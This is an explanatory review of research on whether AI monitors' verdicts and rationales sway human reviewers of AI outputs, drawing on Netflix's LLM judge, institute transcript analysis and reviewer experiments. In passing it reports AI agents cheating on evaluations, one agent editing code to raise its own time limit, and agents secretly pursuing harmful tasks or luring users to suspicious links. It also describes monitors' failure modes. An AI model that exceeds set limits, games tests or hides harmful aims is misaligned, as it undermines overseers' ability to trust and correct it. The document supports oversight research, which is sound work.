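# Whether automated monitors' commentary biases human reviewers of AI outputs

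## What do AI monitors tell human reviewers, and what would count as bias?

An AI monitor, or AI judge, is an AI system that reads another AI system's outputs and scores, flags or comments on them. Companies use monitors to keep bad text away from customers, and government testing institutes use them to find out what an AI system did during a test. People usually still review some of the same outputs, and some current tools show them the monitor's commentary, which can include its verdict, its confidence, its reasons, or a link to the passage it reacted to.

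A monitor's commentary may help a reviewer notice a problem they would otherwise miss, but it may also sway the reviewer toward the monitor's view when the monitor is wrong. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which a panel of people deliberated over AI outputs while reading live AI commentary on them, so most of the evidence comes from the many studies of this influence in similar settings. How monitors work and what they pass on is better documented, because the organisations that run them have described their procedures. Those descriptions do not measure how the commentary affects reviewers.

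### Why a second AI reads the outputs, and why people still do

The most obvious reason to use a monitor is that an AI system can produce more output than people can read. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Netflix in which a language model wrote short explanations of why the service had recommended a film or series. It wrote hundreds of thousands of them a week, more than any team of people could have read.

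AI agents' transcripts are also hard to review because they are long. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a goal over many steps. Its transcript records what it wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports on tests of agents built on nine models, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. Spending an hour on each would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

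Evaluators want transcripts read because a pass rate doesn't show why an agent failed. One agent in those tests refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts, so some of its failures did not reflect a lack of skill. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes using AI tools to find agents that cheated on its tests. It sees such tools as a way to help evaluators review more as agents work for longer at a time.

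People stay involved partly because monitors make mistakes, some of them crude. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) collects working practice from evaluators at both institutes and several other organisations. It reports that monitors, which it calls scanners, sometimes find content that is plainly not in the transcript, sometimes start doing the agent's task instead of grading it, and can favour long outputs or outputs from models similar to themselves. At Netflix, human reviewers found subtler problems in their weekly review that the monitors had missed. Some explanations met every mandatory criterion but were still confusing, and others compared two stand-up specials that shared surface labels but came from very different cultural contexts.

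Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of agents in a computational biology laboratory, that failure is an ordinary part of how agents work and that human oversight will always be necessary, although an agent loses much of its value if people must review its every action. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. They were writing about agents and not monitors, but the same concern applies to monitors, since a reviewer who has seen a monitor be right two hundred times in a row has little reason to check its next remark.

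### Netflix's judge

Netflix tunes one judge for each of three mandatory criteria. Each judge passes or fails every explanation and gives a written reason. After a fail, the software adds the reason to the writing model's instructions and the model tries again, up to three times. Netflix drops any explanation that still fails, but more than 75% passed within that limit.

People come in afterwards. Each week Netflix draws about 300 explanations from three groups (served without revision, served after revision, dropped), with extra weight on newer titles. At least three raters label each explanation, and the majority label counts as the truth. Netflix scores the judge against that majority on three measures: how often it rejects what people reject, how often it passes what people pass, and how often it rejects for the same reason. It scores each individual rater against the majority too. The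 judge then has to satisfy, on every measure,

judge's score ≥ average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

If raters averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the judge would need 84%. When a week's cases are hard, raters disagree more and the threshold drops, so the judge isn't penalized for cases that people also find difficult. In a five-week test on tens of millions of members, the judge stayed above the threshold every week. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of Netflix's October blog post on the same system, lists the jobs that remain with people: in-house experts set the criteria, trained raters write the reference labels and reasons, and staff approve any change to the judge's instructions before it takes effect.

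Kong and colleagues do not say whether the raters see the judge's label before giving their own. If they do, and it sways them, the majority label moves toward the judge's, and the judge's score rises although the judge has not improved. The bias would also affect the judge's tuning, because Netflix adds each week's labels to the tuning data. Dubois and colleagues recommend that the people who label cases for testing a monitor ideally not see its output.

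### Five reviewers and a remark in the margin

In an invented case, five reviewers vote on whether an AI agent broke a rule. The agent was told to run a data analysis without changing the time limit on its experiments. Passi and Singh describe a similar real incident, in which The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI, tried to edit code to extend a time limit its testers had set. In the invented case, a monitor has already read the 400-message transcript and left remarks in the margin. Beside message 212, where the agent changes a number in a settings file, the monitor wrote: "violation, 90% confident; the agent raised its own time limit so that a slow experiment could finish; see message 212."

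"Violation" is the verdict, and 90% is the confidence in it. The clause about the slow experiment is the rationale, the monitor's written reasons. The reference to message 212 would be an evidence pointer if the reviewers received it without a verdict or an argument. The monitor had also picked this transcript out of several thousand before anyone opened the file.

Even selection, which looks like the mildest of these influences, reveals the monitor's rough verdict to reviewers who know that only flagged transcripts reach the panel. Selection also determines which transcripts go unread, so Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to sample unflagged transcripts as well, because otherwise they won't see what the monitor missed.

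Automated monitors tend to give human reviewers a verdict, an explanation and a reference to the relevant part of the transcript together. One example is Inspect Scout, an open-source program that can run monitors over thousands of transcripts in parallel. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the AI Security Institute, presents the program as a joint effort with the software group Meridian Labs. In an example from Meridian Labs' documentation page *LLM Scanner*, a user wants help breaking into a neighbour's wireless network, and the monitor must determine whether the assistant refused. The result has a value (true), an explanation (the assistant clearly refused) and a reference to the message that contains the refusal. According to Meridian Labs, a reviewer who opens a result in the program's viewer sees the explanation with clickable message numbers. Dubois and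 colleagues find that forcing a monitor to cite the relevant section reduces false claims and makes human checking easier.

A judge can also be right to reject an explanation but give a bad reason for it. To check for this, Netflix had another model compare the judge's reasons with those of human raters. On a sample of 300 pairs, that model and trained raters agreed 98.6% of the time on whether two reasons matched. Sometimes a model that made none of the judgements writes the rationale. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a third-party digest, another Netflix system ran several judges on different aspects of a synopsis's accuracy, failed the synopsis if any one of them failed it, and used a separate model to merge their reasons into a single readable explanation.

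How much the monitor's influence matters depends on the reviewers' job. The five reviewers in the example make the final decision, so the influence is welcome if a good monitor improves their votes. If their job is to check the monitor, a reviewer who relies on its remarks is no longer testing it, because its judgment is being compared with itself. If they supply reference labels, the answers engineers use to tune and test later monitors, a mistake copied from the monitor carries over into that work. Netflix's raters do both the checking and the labelling with the same 300 explanations a week, while the judge decides whether to serve or drop each explanation.

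### Informed or biased

One of the five reviewers, call her Ana, skimmed past message 212. After reading the monitor's remark, she goes back to the message, sees that the number is indeed the limit on experiments, and changes her vote to "violation". Nothing is wrong with this influence, because she now has evidence she lacked before and could defend her vote without relying on the monitor's comments. Another reviewer, Ben, had read message 212 and thought it harmless. He sees "violation, 90% confident" and changes his vote without looking at anything further. Ben is biased in the sense that matters for a reviewer of this kind, because he changed his vote without better evidence about what the agent did.

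A reliable monitor's verdict is itself evidence. If Ben knows that the monitor is right 95 times in 100 and that he is right less often, deferring to it may be sensible when he is making a final decision. Seeing him change his vote is therefore not enough to show that he is biased. This reasoning is much weaker when Ben's job is to check the monitor or supply labels, because his judgement is then useful only if it is independent of the monitor's. Even in a final decision, if five panel members all defer, the panel gets roughly one opinion instead of five.

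Suppose instead that the monitor has misread the file, and the number in message 212 is a download timeout, which the rule does not cover. Ana again follows the monitor's remark to the message, sees what the number is, and keeps her vote at "no violation". Ben changes his vote and is wrong. Their votes differ only in this version, where the monitor is wrong. In the original, both switched and both were right, so an observer could not have told them apart.

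### Comparing reviewers with and without commentary

To test this, researchers could randomly assign reviewers to read the same transcripts with or without the monitor's remarks. They would determine independently of the monitor which agents broke the rule, then compare the two groups separately on the transcripts the monitor got right and those it got wrong. The figures below are invented and assume a monitor that is right on 90 out of 100 transcripts.

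| Transcripts | Correct without commentary | Correct with commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor right (90) | 70% | 85% |
| Monitor wrong (10) | 60% | 35% |
| All (100) | 69% | 80% |

Over-reliance means reviewers do worse with the commentary than without it when the monitor is wrong, as in the middle row, which shows a fall of 25 percentage points. Under-reliance means reviewers err even though the monitor is right and they have its commentary, as they do on 15% of the transcripts in the top row. The same reviewers can show both in the same week.

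A study that reported only the bottom row would find a gain of 11 points and recommend the commentary, which might be correct for this monitor on these transcripts. But the gain depends on how often the monitor is right. If reviewers responded to commentary in the same way, a monitor that was right 62.5% of the time would leave their accuracy unchanged at 65%, and one that was right half the time would lower it to 60%. If an organisation moved its monitor to a new kind of agent, the monitor's accuracy could fall below 62.5% without anyone noticing.

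The column without commentary is just as necessary. On the transcripts that the monitor misjudges, reviewers' judgements were wrong 40% of the time with no monitor present and 65% of the time with its commentary in view, so the commentary does not explain all of the errors. Transcripts that a monitor misjudges may well be hard for people too. A study that counts only how often people agree with a wrong AI will therefore overstate the AI's influence.

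A monitor can be wrong by raising a false alarm or by missing a real violation. When it misses a violation, it may make no comment at all, and reviewers may take that as a sign that the output contains no violations, so the two kinds of error should be reported separately. Reviewers' accuracy also depends on both how well they tell violations from harmless acts and how readily they call anything a violation, and commentary could affect these in different ways.

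### Weight of advice

Some studies use the same reviewers twice: they record a first judgement, show the advice, and record a final one. For judgements on a numerical scale, researchers can then compute the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the person travelled:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose Ana first rates the severity of the agent's conduct at 3 out of 10. She then sees the monitor's rating of 8 and changes hers to 5. Her weight of advice is (5 − 3) ÷ (8 − 3) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the monitor, 0.5 means she chose the midpoint between the two ratings, and 1 means she adopted the monitor's rating. The measure is undefined when the monitor's rating equals her first rating, because the formula would divide by zero.

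A high weight is not in itself a fault, because it doesn't measure who was right. If the true severity was 8, Ana's move cut her error from 5 points to 3, and she should have moved further. If it was 3, her first answer was correct and the move put her 2 points off. If it was 4, she was 1 point off both before and after. The weight is 0.4 in all three cases, whether she moved because she reread message 212 or because an 8 was on the screen.

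How far she ought to move depends on how good the monitor is compared with her. If neither leans systematically high or low and their errors are independent, the weight that makes her expected squared error smallest is

best weight = r² ÷ (r² + m²)

where r is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the reviewer's errors and m that of the monitor's. A reviewer whose ratings are typically 2 points off, advised by a monitor that is typically 1 point off, should give the advice a weight of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, so that 0.4 would be too little. With the two error sizes swapped the best weight is 0.2, and 0.4 is too much.

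Averages also need careful interpretation, because different behavior can produce the same mean. A panel's mean weight of 0.4 could come from five people who each moved two-fifths of the way toward the monitor's number, or from two who copied it and three who ignored it.

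## Do reviewers of AI outputs follow the AI's verdict when it is wrong?

In the closest experiment, reviewers did follow wrong verdicts, at least when they saw more than the verdict alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to fact-check sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. Some worked unaided, and others saw all or part of an AI fact-checker's output. On the sentences the checker misjudged, unaided reviewers were right 61.5% of the time, while those who saw its evidence, rationale and verdict were right only about 45% of the time.

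The experiment had most features of the comparison described in the previous section, but the reviewers were crowdworkers who each worked alone and judged single sentences, which are much easier to check than a 400-message transcript.

### Fact-checking Gemini's sentences

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In one example, a user asks why some lakes are green, Gemini's answer mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the reviewer has to check the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority rating counted as the correct answer.

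The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro the researchers had trained on human fact-checks. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, threw out badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict from the rest. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so 24 out of 40 would be 60%.

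The reviewers came from Prolific, a website where people do paid tasks. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. In a first wave, 475 people rated the sentences unaided and were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority vote on each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%, still below the checker's 87.7%.

Jain and colleagues therefore looked for sentences where people could still improve on the checker's verdicts, and found them where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those 280 sentences the checker was right only 60.5% of the time, and unaided people did better. The main results come from this set, and reviewers might treat a monitor that errs once in fifty sentences quite differently from one that errs on four in ten.

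### Ten versions of the screen

The second wave had ten groups of reviewers, and each reviewer was in only one. One group worked unaided, eight saw different selections from the checker's output, and one saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. In the table, "evidence" means word-for-word quotations from web pages, with links. Reviewers who saw evidence always saw the search results too.

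| What reviewers saw | Correct on all 280 sentences | Correct where the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Verdict | Slightly above unaided, not significant | Lower, not significant |
| Verdict and confidence | Slightly above unaided, not significant | Significantly lower |
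| Evidence and rationale | Slightly above unaided, not significant | Lower, not significant |
| Evidence, rationale and confidence | Slightly above unaided, not significant | Lower, not significant |
| Evidence, rationale and verdict | 69.8%, not significant | About 45%, significantly lower |
| Evidence, rationale, verdict and confidence | Slightly above unaided, not significant | Significantly lower |
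| Two opposing outputs | 64.9%, not significant | No significant change |

(One chart caption gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but 67.3% appears repeatedly in the text and fits the other numbers.)

Reviewers shown the evidence, rationale and verdict together were 69.8% accurate overall, close to the unaided 67.3%, but this average combines a large gain with a large loss. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86% where the checker was right and fell from 61.5% to about 45% where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues plot the last figure without printing it, but it can be calculated from the others. If reviewers scored 86% on the three-fifths of sentences the checker got right and 69.8% overall, they must have scored about 45% on the rest.

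The researchers scored every rating as either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so a reviewer who was wrong about a sentence the checker had misjudged had almost always given the same answer as the checker. On these sentences, unaided reviewers gave the checker's wrong answer 38.5% of the time without seeing its verdict. Reviewers who saw its evidence, rationale and verdict did so about 55% of the time. The commentary therefore accounts for 16 or 17 wrong answers in every 100. Reviewers who saw it still rejected the checker's wrong verdict nearly half the time.

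Showing reviewers only the evidence had a different effect. Where the checker was right, it raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, about half the gain from the fuller output. Where the checker was wrong, reviewers scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference too small to mean much. This was a harder test of evidence pointers than it may seem, because the quotations came from a run that had reached the checker's final verdict. On a misjudged sentence, they therefore came from research that had reached the wrong verdict. Reviewers who saw only those quotations could apparently still come to a different conclusion.

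Some of these findings are more secure than others. The researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with one unaided group, and with that many comparisons a result or two can look significant by chance. The harm from showing evidence, rationale and verdict together, with or without confidence (both p < 0.001), would still be significant after a strict correction for nine tests, but the overall benefit of evidence (p = 0.023) and the harm from a verdict with confidence (p = 0.042) would not.

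Jain and colleagues did not find significant over-reliance when reviewers saw only the AI's verdict, the simplest form a monitor's remark can take. But those reviewers still scored somewhat lower than unaided reviewers on sentences the AI had misjudged. This result looks fairly similar to the one for a verdict with a full written case behind it, although only the latter was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that a verdict with a full written case is harmful, but no good reason to think that a bare verdict is harmless.

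The researchers tried to reduce over-reliance by showing reviewers a case against the checker's verdict as well as a case for it. Reviewers saw two complete outputs side by side, one arguing for "accurate" and the other for "inaccurate", both without confidence scores. They didn't over-rely on the checker, but they also benefited less from it when it was right. Their overall accuracy was the lowest of the ten groups, although not significantly below that of unaided reviewers. This was a weak version of the idea because the researchers had not trained the checker to argue both sides, and reviewers had twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition, so some may have stopped reading.

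### What the best display depends on

If the goal is to get the most judgements right, it may be worth accepting lower reviewer accuracy on the sentences the checker misjudges. If reviewers kept responding as they did on these 280 sentences while the checker's accuracy varied, simple arithmetic suggests that showing evidence, rationale and verdict would beat showing nothing whenever the checker was right more than about 53% of the time, and would beat showing evidence alone above about 74%. This assumption is generous, since reviewers may respond differently to easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues did find that some of the fuller displays outperformed evidence alone on sentences where the checker was more confident.

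Only the cases the monitor misjudged matter for reviewers whose job is to catch its mistakes. On those cases, reviewers gave about a quarter fewer correct answers when they saw the fuller output.

The researchers also tested a division of labour that avoids some of this conflict. The checker decided alone when its confidence was above 62%, and people with evidence on their screens decided the rest. The combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone and 89.3% when the people worked unaided. Some of the two-point difference between aided and unaided people may be due to practice, because the researchers had opened the aided version to all previous participants. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

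### Warnings, bonuses and practice

All of the over-reliance occurred despite written warnings. Before they started, reviewers in the assisted groups read that the checker was still learning and could make mistakes, and that they should use its information only as far as they judged it valid. On the screen, a blue box titled "Experimental AI-generated Fact-check" carried another warning that the contents could mislead, and the words "could be incorrect" appeared next to each verdict. No group saw the same output without warnings, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the warnings reduced over-reliance.

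Paying reviewers for accuracy didn't remove the effect either. In a side study, reviewers received a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences that the checker misjudged, the bonus raised unaided reviewers' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, so people evidently could try harder. Yet reviewers who saw the checker's evidence, rationale and verdict still did significantly worse on these sentences than unaided reviewers with the same bonus. The estimated gap was wider than without the bonus, partly because the unaided group had improved.

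On average, assisted reviewers were not rushing, since every form of assistance increased the time they spent on a sentence. Measuring diligence by time on task would therefore not have revealed a problem in the group that was most often misled.

The third wave's results are less encouraging for evidence pointers. The researchers ran the unaided condition again on all 1,918 sentences, along with evidence alone and the two fullest outputs, and let earlier participants return. By then, many had practised on this task or on similar fact-checking work for other teams. Unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% on the full set, and from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% on the 280 difficult sentences.

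Evidence did not measurably help these better reviewers. When they saw everything, including the checker's confidence score, their accuracy on the difficult sentences fell to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Without the confidence score, the fall was not statistically significant. Plausibly, the reviewers had improved and the checker had not, so its verdicts were less useful to them but could still mislead them. The comparison is less well controlled than in the second wave because the same person could take part in several conditions.

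Evidence produced a significant gain in only one of the three comparisons, with no significant gain in the bonus study or the third wave. It never did significant harm, while fuller output did some form of harm in all three. The results from Jain and colleagues therefore give stronger support to the claim that showing reviewers evidence and hiding the verdict is safe than to the claim that it makes them more accurate.

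### Two suggested answers

A later study with broader material, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seems at first to confirm the over-reliance. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 items from nine sources, mostly test questions in science, reading comprehension, logic and factual search. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer them, then gave people the items on which it was least confident. Some of those people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The main comparison uses 122 items.

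Seeing the two suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. When the researchers took a majority vote on each item, accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%. On the 46 items where the model's first choice was right, individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 where it was wrong, individual accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, not a significant change.

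When the model was wrong, people did no worse with its suggestions than without them, so this pattern isn't over-reliance in the sense used here, though Xu and colleagues call it that. Even a perfectly sensible reviewer would gain more from seeing a correct answer than from seeing an incorrect one.

The paper also reports that when the model was wrong, people adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time, and were right less often (22.0%) than those who rejected both (28.9%). But some people would have given the same wrong answer unaided, as they did in the Gemini experiment. Those who adopted a suggestion may also have found the question hardest, and so would have done worse anyway.

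A small harm is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on wrong items runs from a fall of 2.2 percentage points to a rise of 12.7. The interval excludes a fall as large as the fact-checkers' 16 points, although people who were right only 19.3% of the time unaided had little accuracy to lose. The format may also have helped, because a reviewer who saw two answers could find the correct one in second place. A monitor that gives a single wrong verdict provides no correct alternative.

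On 15 of the 191 low-confidence items in the wider set, both suggestions were wrong, most unaided people were right, and most assisted people were wrong, which looks like over-reliance. These items included jokes from cartoon captions, which people often understand better than language models, and tedious logic puzzles, where accepting a suggested answer saved work. About three people answered each item, so some majorities would have changed by chance. On another 18 items, assisted people reached the right answer despite two wrong suggestions.

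A small part of the study, in which people read conversations or action logs and decided whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, is closer to monitoring than the Gemini experiment is. In some transcripts, an agent carried out a legitimate task while secretly attempting a harmful one. In others, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get the user to click on a suspicious link, or defended a false answer to a factual question. The main comparison included only 17 of these transcripts. People made 51 judgements on them in each condition, and got 26 right without the AI's suggestions and 35 right with them. Where the suggestions corrected the majority's view, the assistant was misbehaving, so the AI's remarks had prompted people to reconsider conduct they would have let pass. A monitor is supposed to have this effect, but 17 transcripts are too few to establish it.

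A monitor's stated confidence may not help reviewers catch its errors. Across all 306 transcripts of this kind, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Jain and colleagues' checker had confidence scores that tracked its accuracy fairly well, so they used them to decide which sentences people should judge. A reviewer who reads "violation, 90% confident" beside message 212 can't assume that the 90% is as reliable as those scores.

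### Expert labels that move toward the AI's

An earlier and much smaller experiment suggests that an AI's verdict can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy specialists labelled the topics in transcripts of interviews about India's AI policy. The work resembles that of the raters who supply reference labels for an AI judge, although the transcripts were of human speech rather than AI output. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and was told to check and correct GPT-4's labels on another. Every transcript was labelled both ways, by different experts.

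The experts' agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, averaged 43.9% when they worked unaided and 71.5% when they could see its labels. The increase varied widely between experts. One went from 29.0% on one transcript to 84.4% on the other, and another only from 59.6% to 62.2%. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with the labels, going from 96 words a minute to 225, whereas the fact-checkers slowed down.

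The experiment shows that experts moved toward the AI's labels, but not whether they moved toward error, because nobody established which labels were correct. GPT-4 may have reminded them of topics they had overlooked. Even so, labels from experts who have seen the AI's answers are a problem for testing the AI. Although GPT-4 had not improved, the share of its labels counted as correct was 44.0% when judged against unaided experts and 71.4% when judged against experts who had seen its labels on the same transcripts.

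Some researchers avoid this problem by hiding the AI's verdict from human raters. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rated a sample of work that participants had produced with language models, without seeing the scores an AI judge had given the same work. The AI judge's average scores were higher than theirs, at 3.85 against 3.52 for work from OpenAI's GPT models and 3.56 against 3.40 for work from Anthropic's Claude models. If the raters had seen the judge's scores first, they might have moved their own scores closer, which would have hidden part of the gap.

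### Reviewers who worked alone

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were crowdworkers. Xu and colleagues recruited theirs from a group on Prolific with experience of evaluating AI, but they were still lay people, and some of the questions were on graduate-level science. None of them worked as evaluators at a testing institute. Such evaluators know how the monitor tends to behave, can ask a colleague, and may have to defend a finding to the company whose model they tested, so they might resist a wrong remark more easily. The third wave of the Gemini experiment is a reason not to count on this, since practised reviewers were better at the task but still lost accuracy when they saw everything.

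In the two larger studies, the researchers also calculated the majority votes from judgements that reviewers made separately, without discussion. Reviewers therefore could not tell each other that the monitor had misread the evidence, or repeat its mistake with more conviction.

Only the experts in the study by Choi and colleagues talked to one another, in an earlier stage where they had to agree on a list of topics. Two of them had seen GPT-4's proposed topics and two had not. The first pair mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's topics and arrived at 12, while the unaided pair arrived at 27. All four then discussed both lists and settled on 20 topics. Five of these were topics that the unaided pair had thought important and GPT-4 had missed. One was policing and surveillance, which took up only a small part of the interviews but was firmly defended by the experts in the discussion.

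## Do explanations and running remarks sway reviewers more than a bare verdict?

A written rationale probably sways reviewers more than a bare verdict does, although the added effect is small in some studies and undetectable in others. The most relevant evidence is a field experiment in which people screening proposals followed GPT-4's recommendations more readily when it gave reasons, but did not make better decisions. There is much less evidence on running remarks, which reviewers see step by step while they are still reading. The most similar experiment added a moving graph of audience reactions to a televised election debate.

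### GPT-4's advice on health proposals

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in the screening of entries to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, a competition for social ventures run by MIT Solve. In 3,002 decisions, 228 screeners judged whether 48 proposals met the minimum standard for the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI help, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or the same recommendation with a written rationale.

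People had written the proposals, so this was not a review of AI outputs, and GPT-4 is much weaker than the models available as monitors today. The job was otherwise similar to a review panel's, because screeners applied a fixed list of criteria to a document that an AI had already judged, and their decisions had real consequences.

The 2025 paper found that screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to side with GPT-4, especially when it advised rejection. Screeners who also saw its rationale agreed with it even more often, but their decisions were no better than those of screeners who saw only the recommendation. Both groups still made better decisions than screeners without AI help.

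A newer version is less favourable to rationales. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a trade-press article that quotes the newer version, bare recommendations improved decision quality but recommendations with rationales did not, "despite inducing higher compliance". A decision counted as correct if it matched the view of an independent expert panel. Screeners who read rationales rejected more proposals that the panel would have advanced and were less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was wrong.

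The compliance figures are second-hand, from a blog post by the consultancy Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, against 54% when they couldn't see its recommendation. On these figures, seeing the recommendation changed roughly one decision in five.

It is odd that the two AI conditions have the same figure if rationales raised compliance. Perhaps rationales made screeners more likely to follow GPT-4's rejections and less likely to follow its approvals, leaving the total about the same. That would fit the errors Okoone describes, since screeners with rationales wrongly advanced fewer proposals and wrongly rejected more.

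Whether such a shift is harmful depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. MIT Solve loses a promising venture when it wrongly rejects one. An institute testing a dangerous AI system might accept some false alarms in exchange for fewer missed violations. A rationale that made reviewers more willing to call an act a violation could then be useful, even though it wouldn't make them any better at telling violations from harmless acts.

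### The same data, read more favourably

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues originally drew a different lesson from this experiment. Their 2024 working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, reported that AI help made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on a subjective criterion, screeners followed it 12 points more often with its rationale than without. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass or failed a proposal on an objective criterion. Experts and non-experts responded alike.

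That paper warned that screeners sometimes accepted GPT-4's reasons uncritically, but it mainly recommended that they develop "AI interaction expertise", meaning skill in questioning and using an AI's advice. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary for executives, described the version with rationales as particularly effective because screeners were more likely to follow it. Later versions of the paper gave more weight to whether the decisions were good, which made screeners' compliance look like a problem.

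The difference between objective and subjective criteria may matter more for monitoring than the overall averages do. A reviewer can check whether an agent edited a settings file by looking at the file, but judging whether the agent was being deceptive takes far more interpretation. If the MIT Solve result carries over to monitoring, a monitor's reasons would influence reviewers most on subjective questions like deception.

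### When reasons help and when they only convince

In principle, a rationale should make a monitor's mistakes easier to catch. A reviewer who sees only a verdict has 400 messages to search. If the monitor also gives its reasons, the reviewer can go to message 212 and find, as Ana did, that the number there is only a download timeout.

Some of the MIT Solve data fit this account. Lane and colleagues tracked screeners' mouse activity. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked more were also more likely to overrule the model, particularly when they had its rationale. Looking closely may not have caused the disagreement, though, because screeners who already doubted GPT-4 may have clicked around for reasons to reject its advice.

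But a rationale helps in this way only if someone checks it, and checking takes far longer than reading. A reviewer can read the monitor's sentence about the time limit in a few seconds but may need several minutes to work out what the number in the file controls. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so the quality of the writing is a poor substitute for checking, though a tempting one. Relying on it is sometimes reasonable with a human colleague, since a person who can explain a decision clearly has often thought about it.

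A rationale also may not describe how the monitor reached its verdict. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite evidence that reasoning traces, the steps some models write out before answering, do not faithfully represent the computation behind the answer. A reviewer who finds the reasons sound has learned that a good case for the verdict exists, but the monitor might have written an equally good case for the opposite verdict.

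An explanation can draw attention away from the work being checked. In the eye-tracking study *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who received explanations with an AI's advice looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. They welcomed the explanations, and several said these made them more willing to act on the advice, but they did not accept significantly more of it. Less checking therefore doesn't always produce a detectable increase in agreement.

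Earlier experiments found a clearer effect on agreement. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as they were, on three sets of questions. The advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

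Si and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about language models in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023). People who checked factual claims with a model's explanations were faster than people who used a search engine and about as accurate, but they relied too much on the explanations that were wrong. Showing them a case for and a case against each claim reduced this over-reliance but gave no significant advantage over search. Two opposing outputs had a similar effect on the reviewers of Gemini's sentences.

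A rationale can also mislead people through what it emphasizes. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered questions, read an AI's analysis and then revised their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but all but one of the models also did some harm. Some participants wrote that they had deferred to the analysis because it seemed expert. Others had fixed on a detail it stressed or a bad outcome it made vivid. A monitor's rationale for a "violation" verdict usually describes something bad the agent did or might have done, which may partly explain why GPT-4's reasons had the most effect on rejections.

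Not every study finds that explanations reduce accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from an AI that combined several kinds of input, found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, a gain of 2 to 4 percentage points. When the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true rate with explanations could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 44%, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate harm. The paper also cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

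Together, these experiments show that adding reasons often makes people more willing to go along with an AI but seldom helps them spot its mistakes. If the AI is usually right, going along with it more often can still raise their overall accuracy.

### How persuasive AI arguments have become

Language models are now more persuasive than almost anyone a reviewer is likely to meet. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a British policy question by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and measured how far their agreement moved on a 100-point scale. AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had picked the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win cash prizes.

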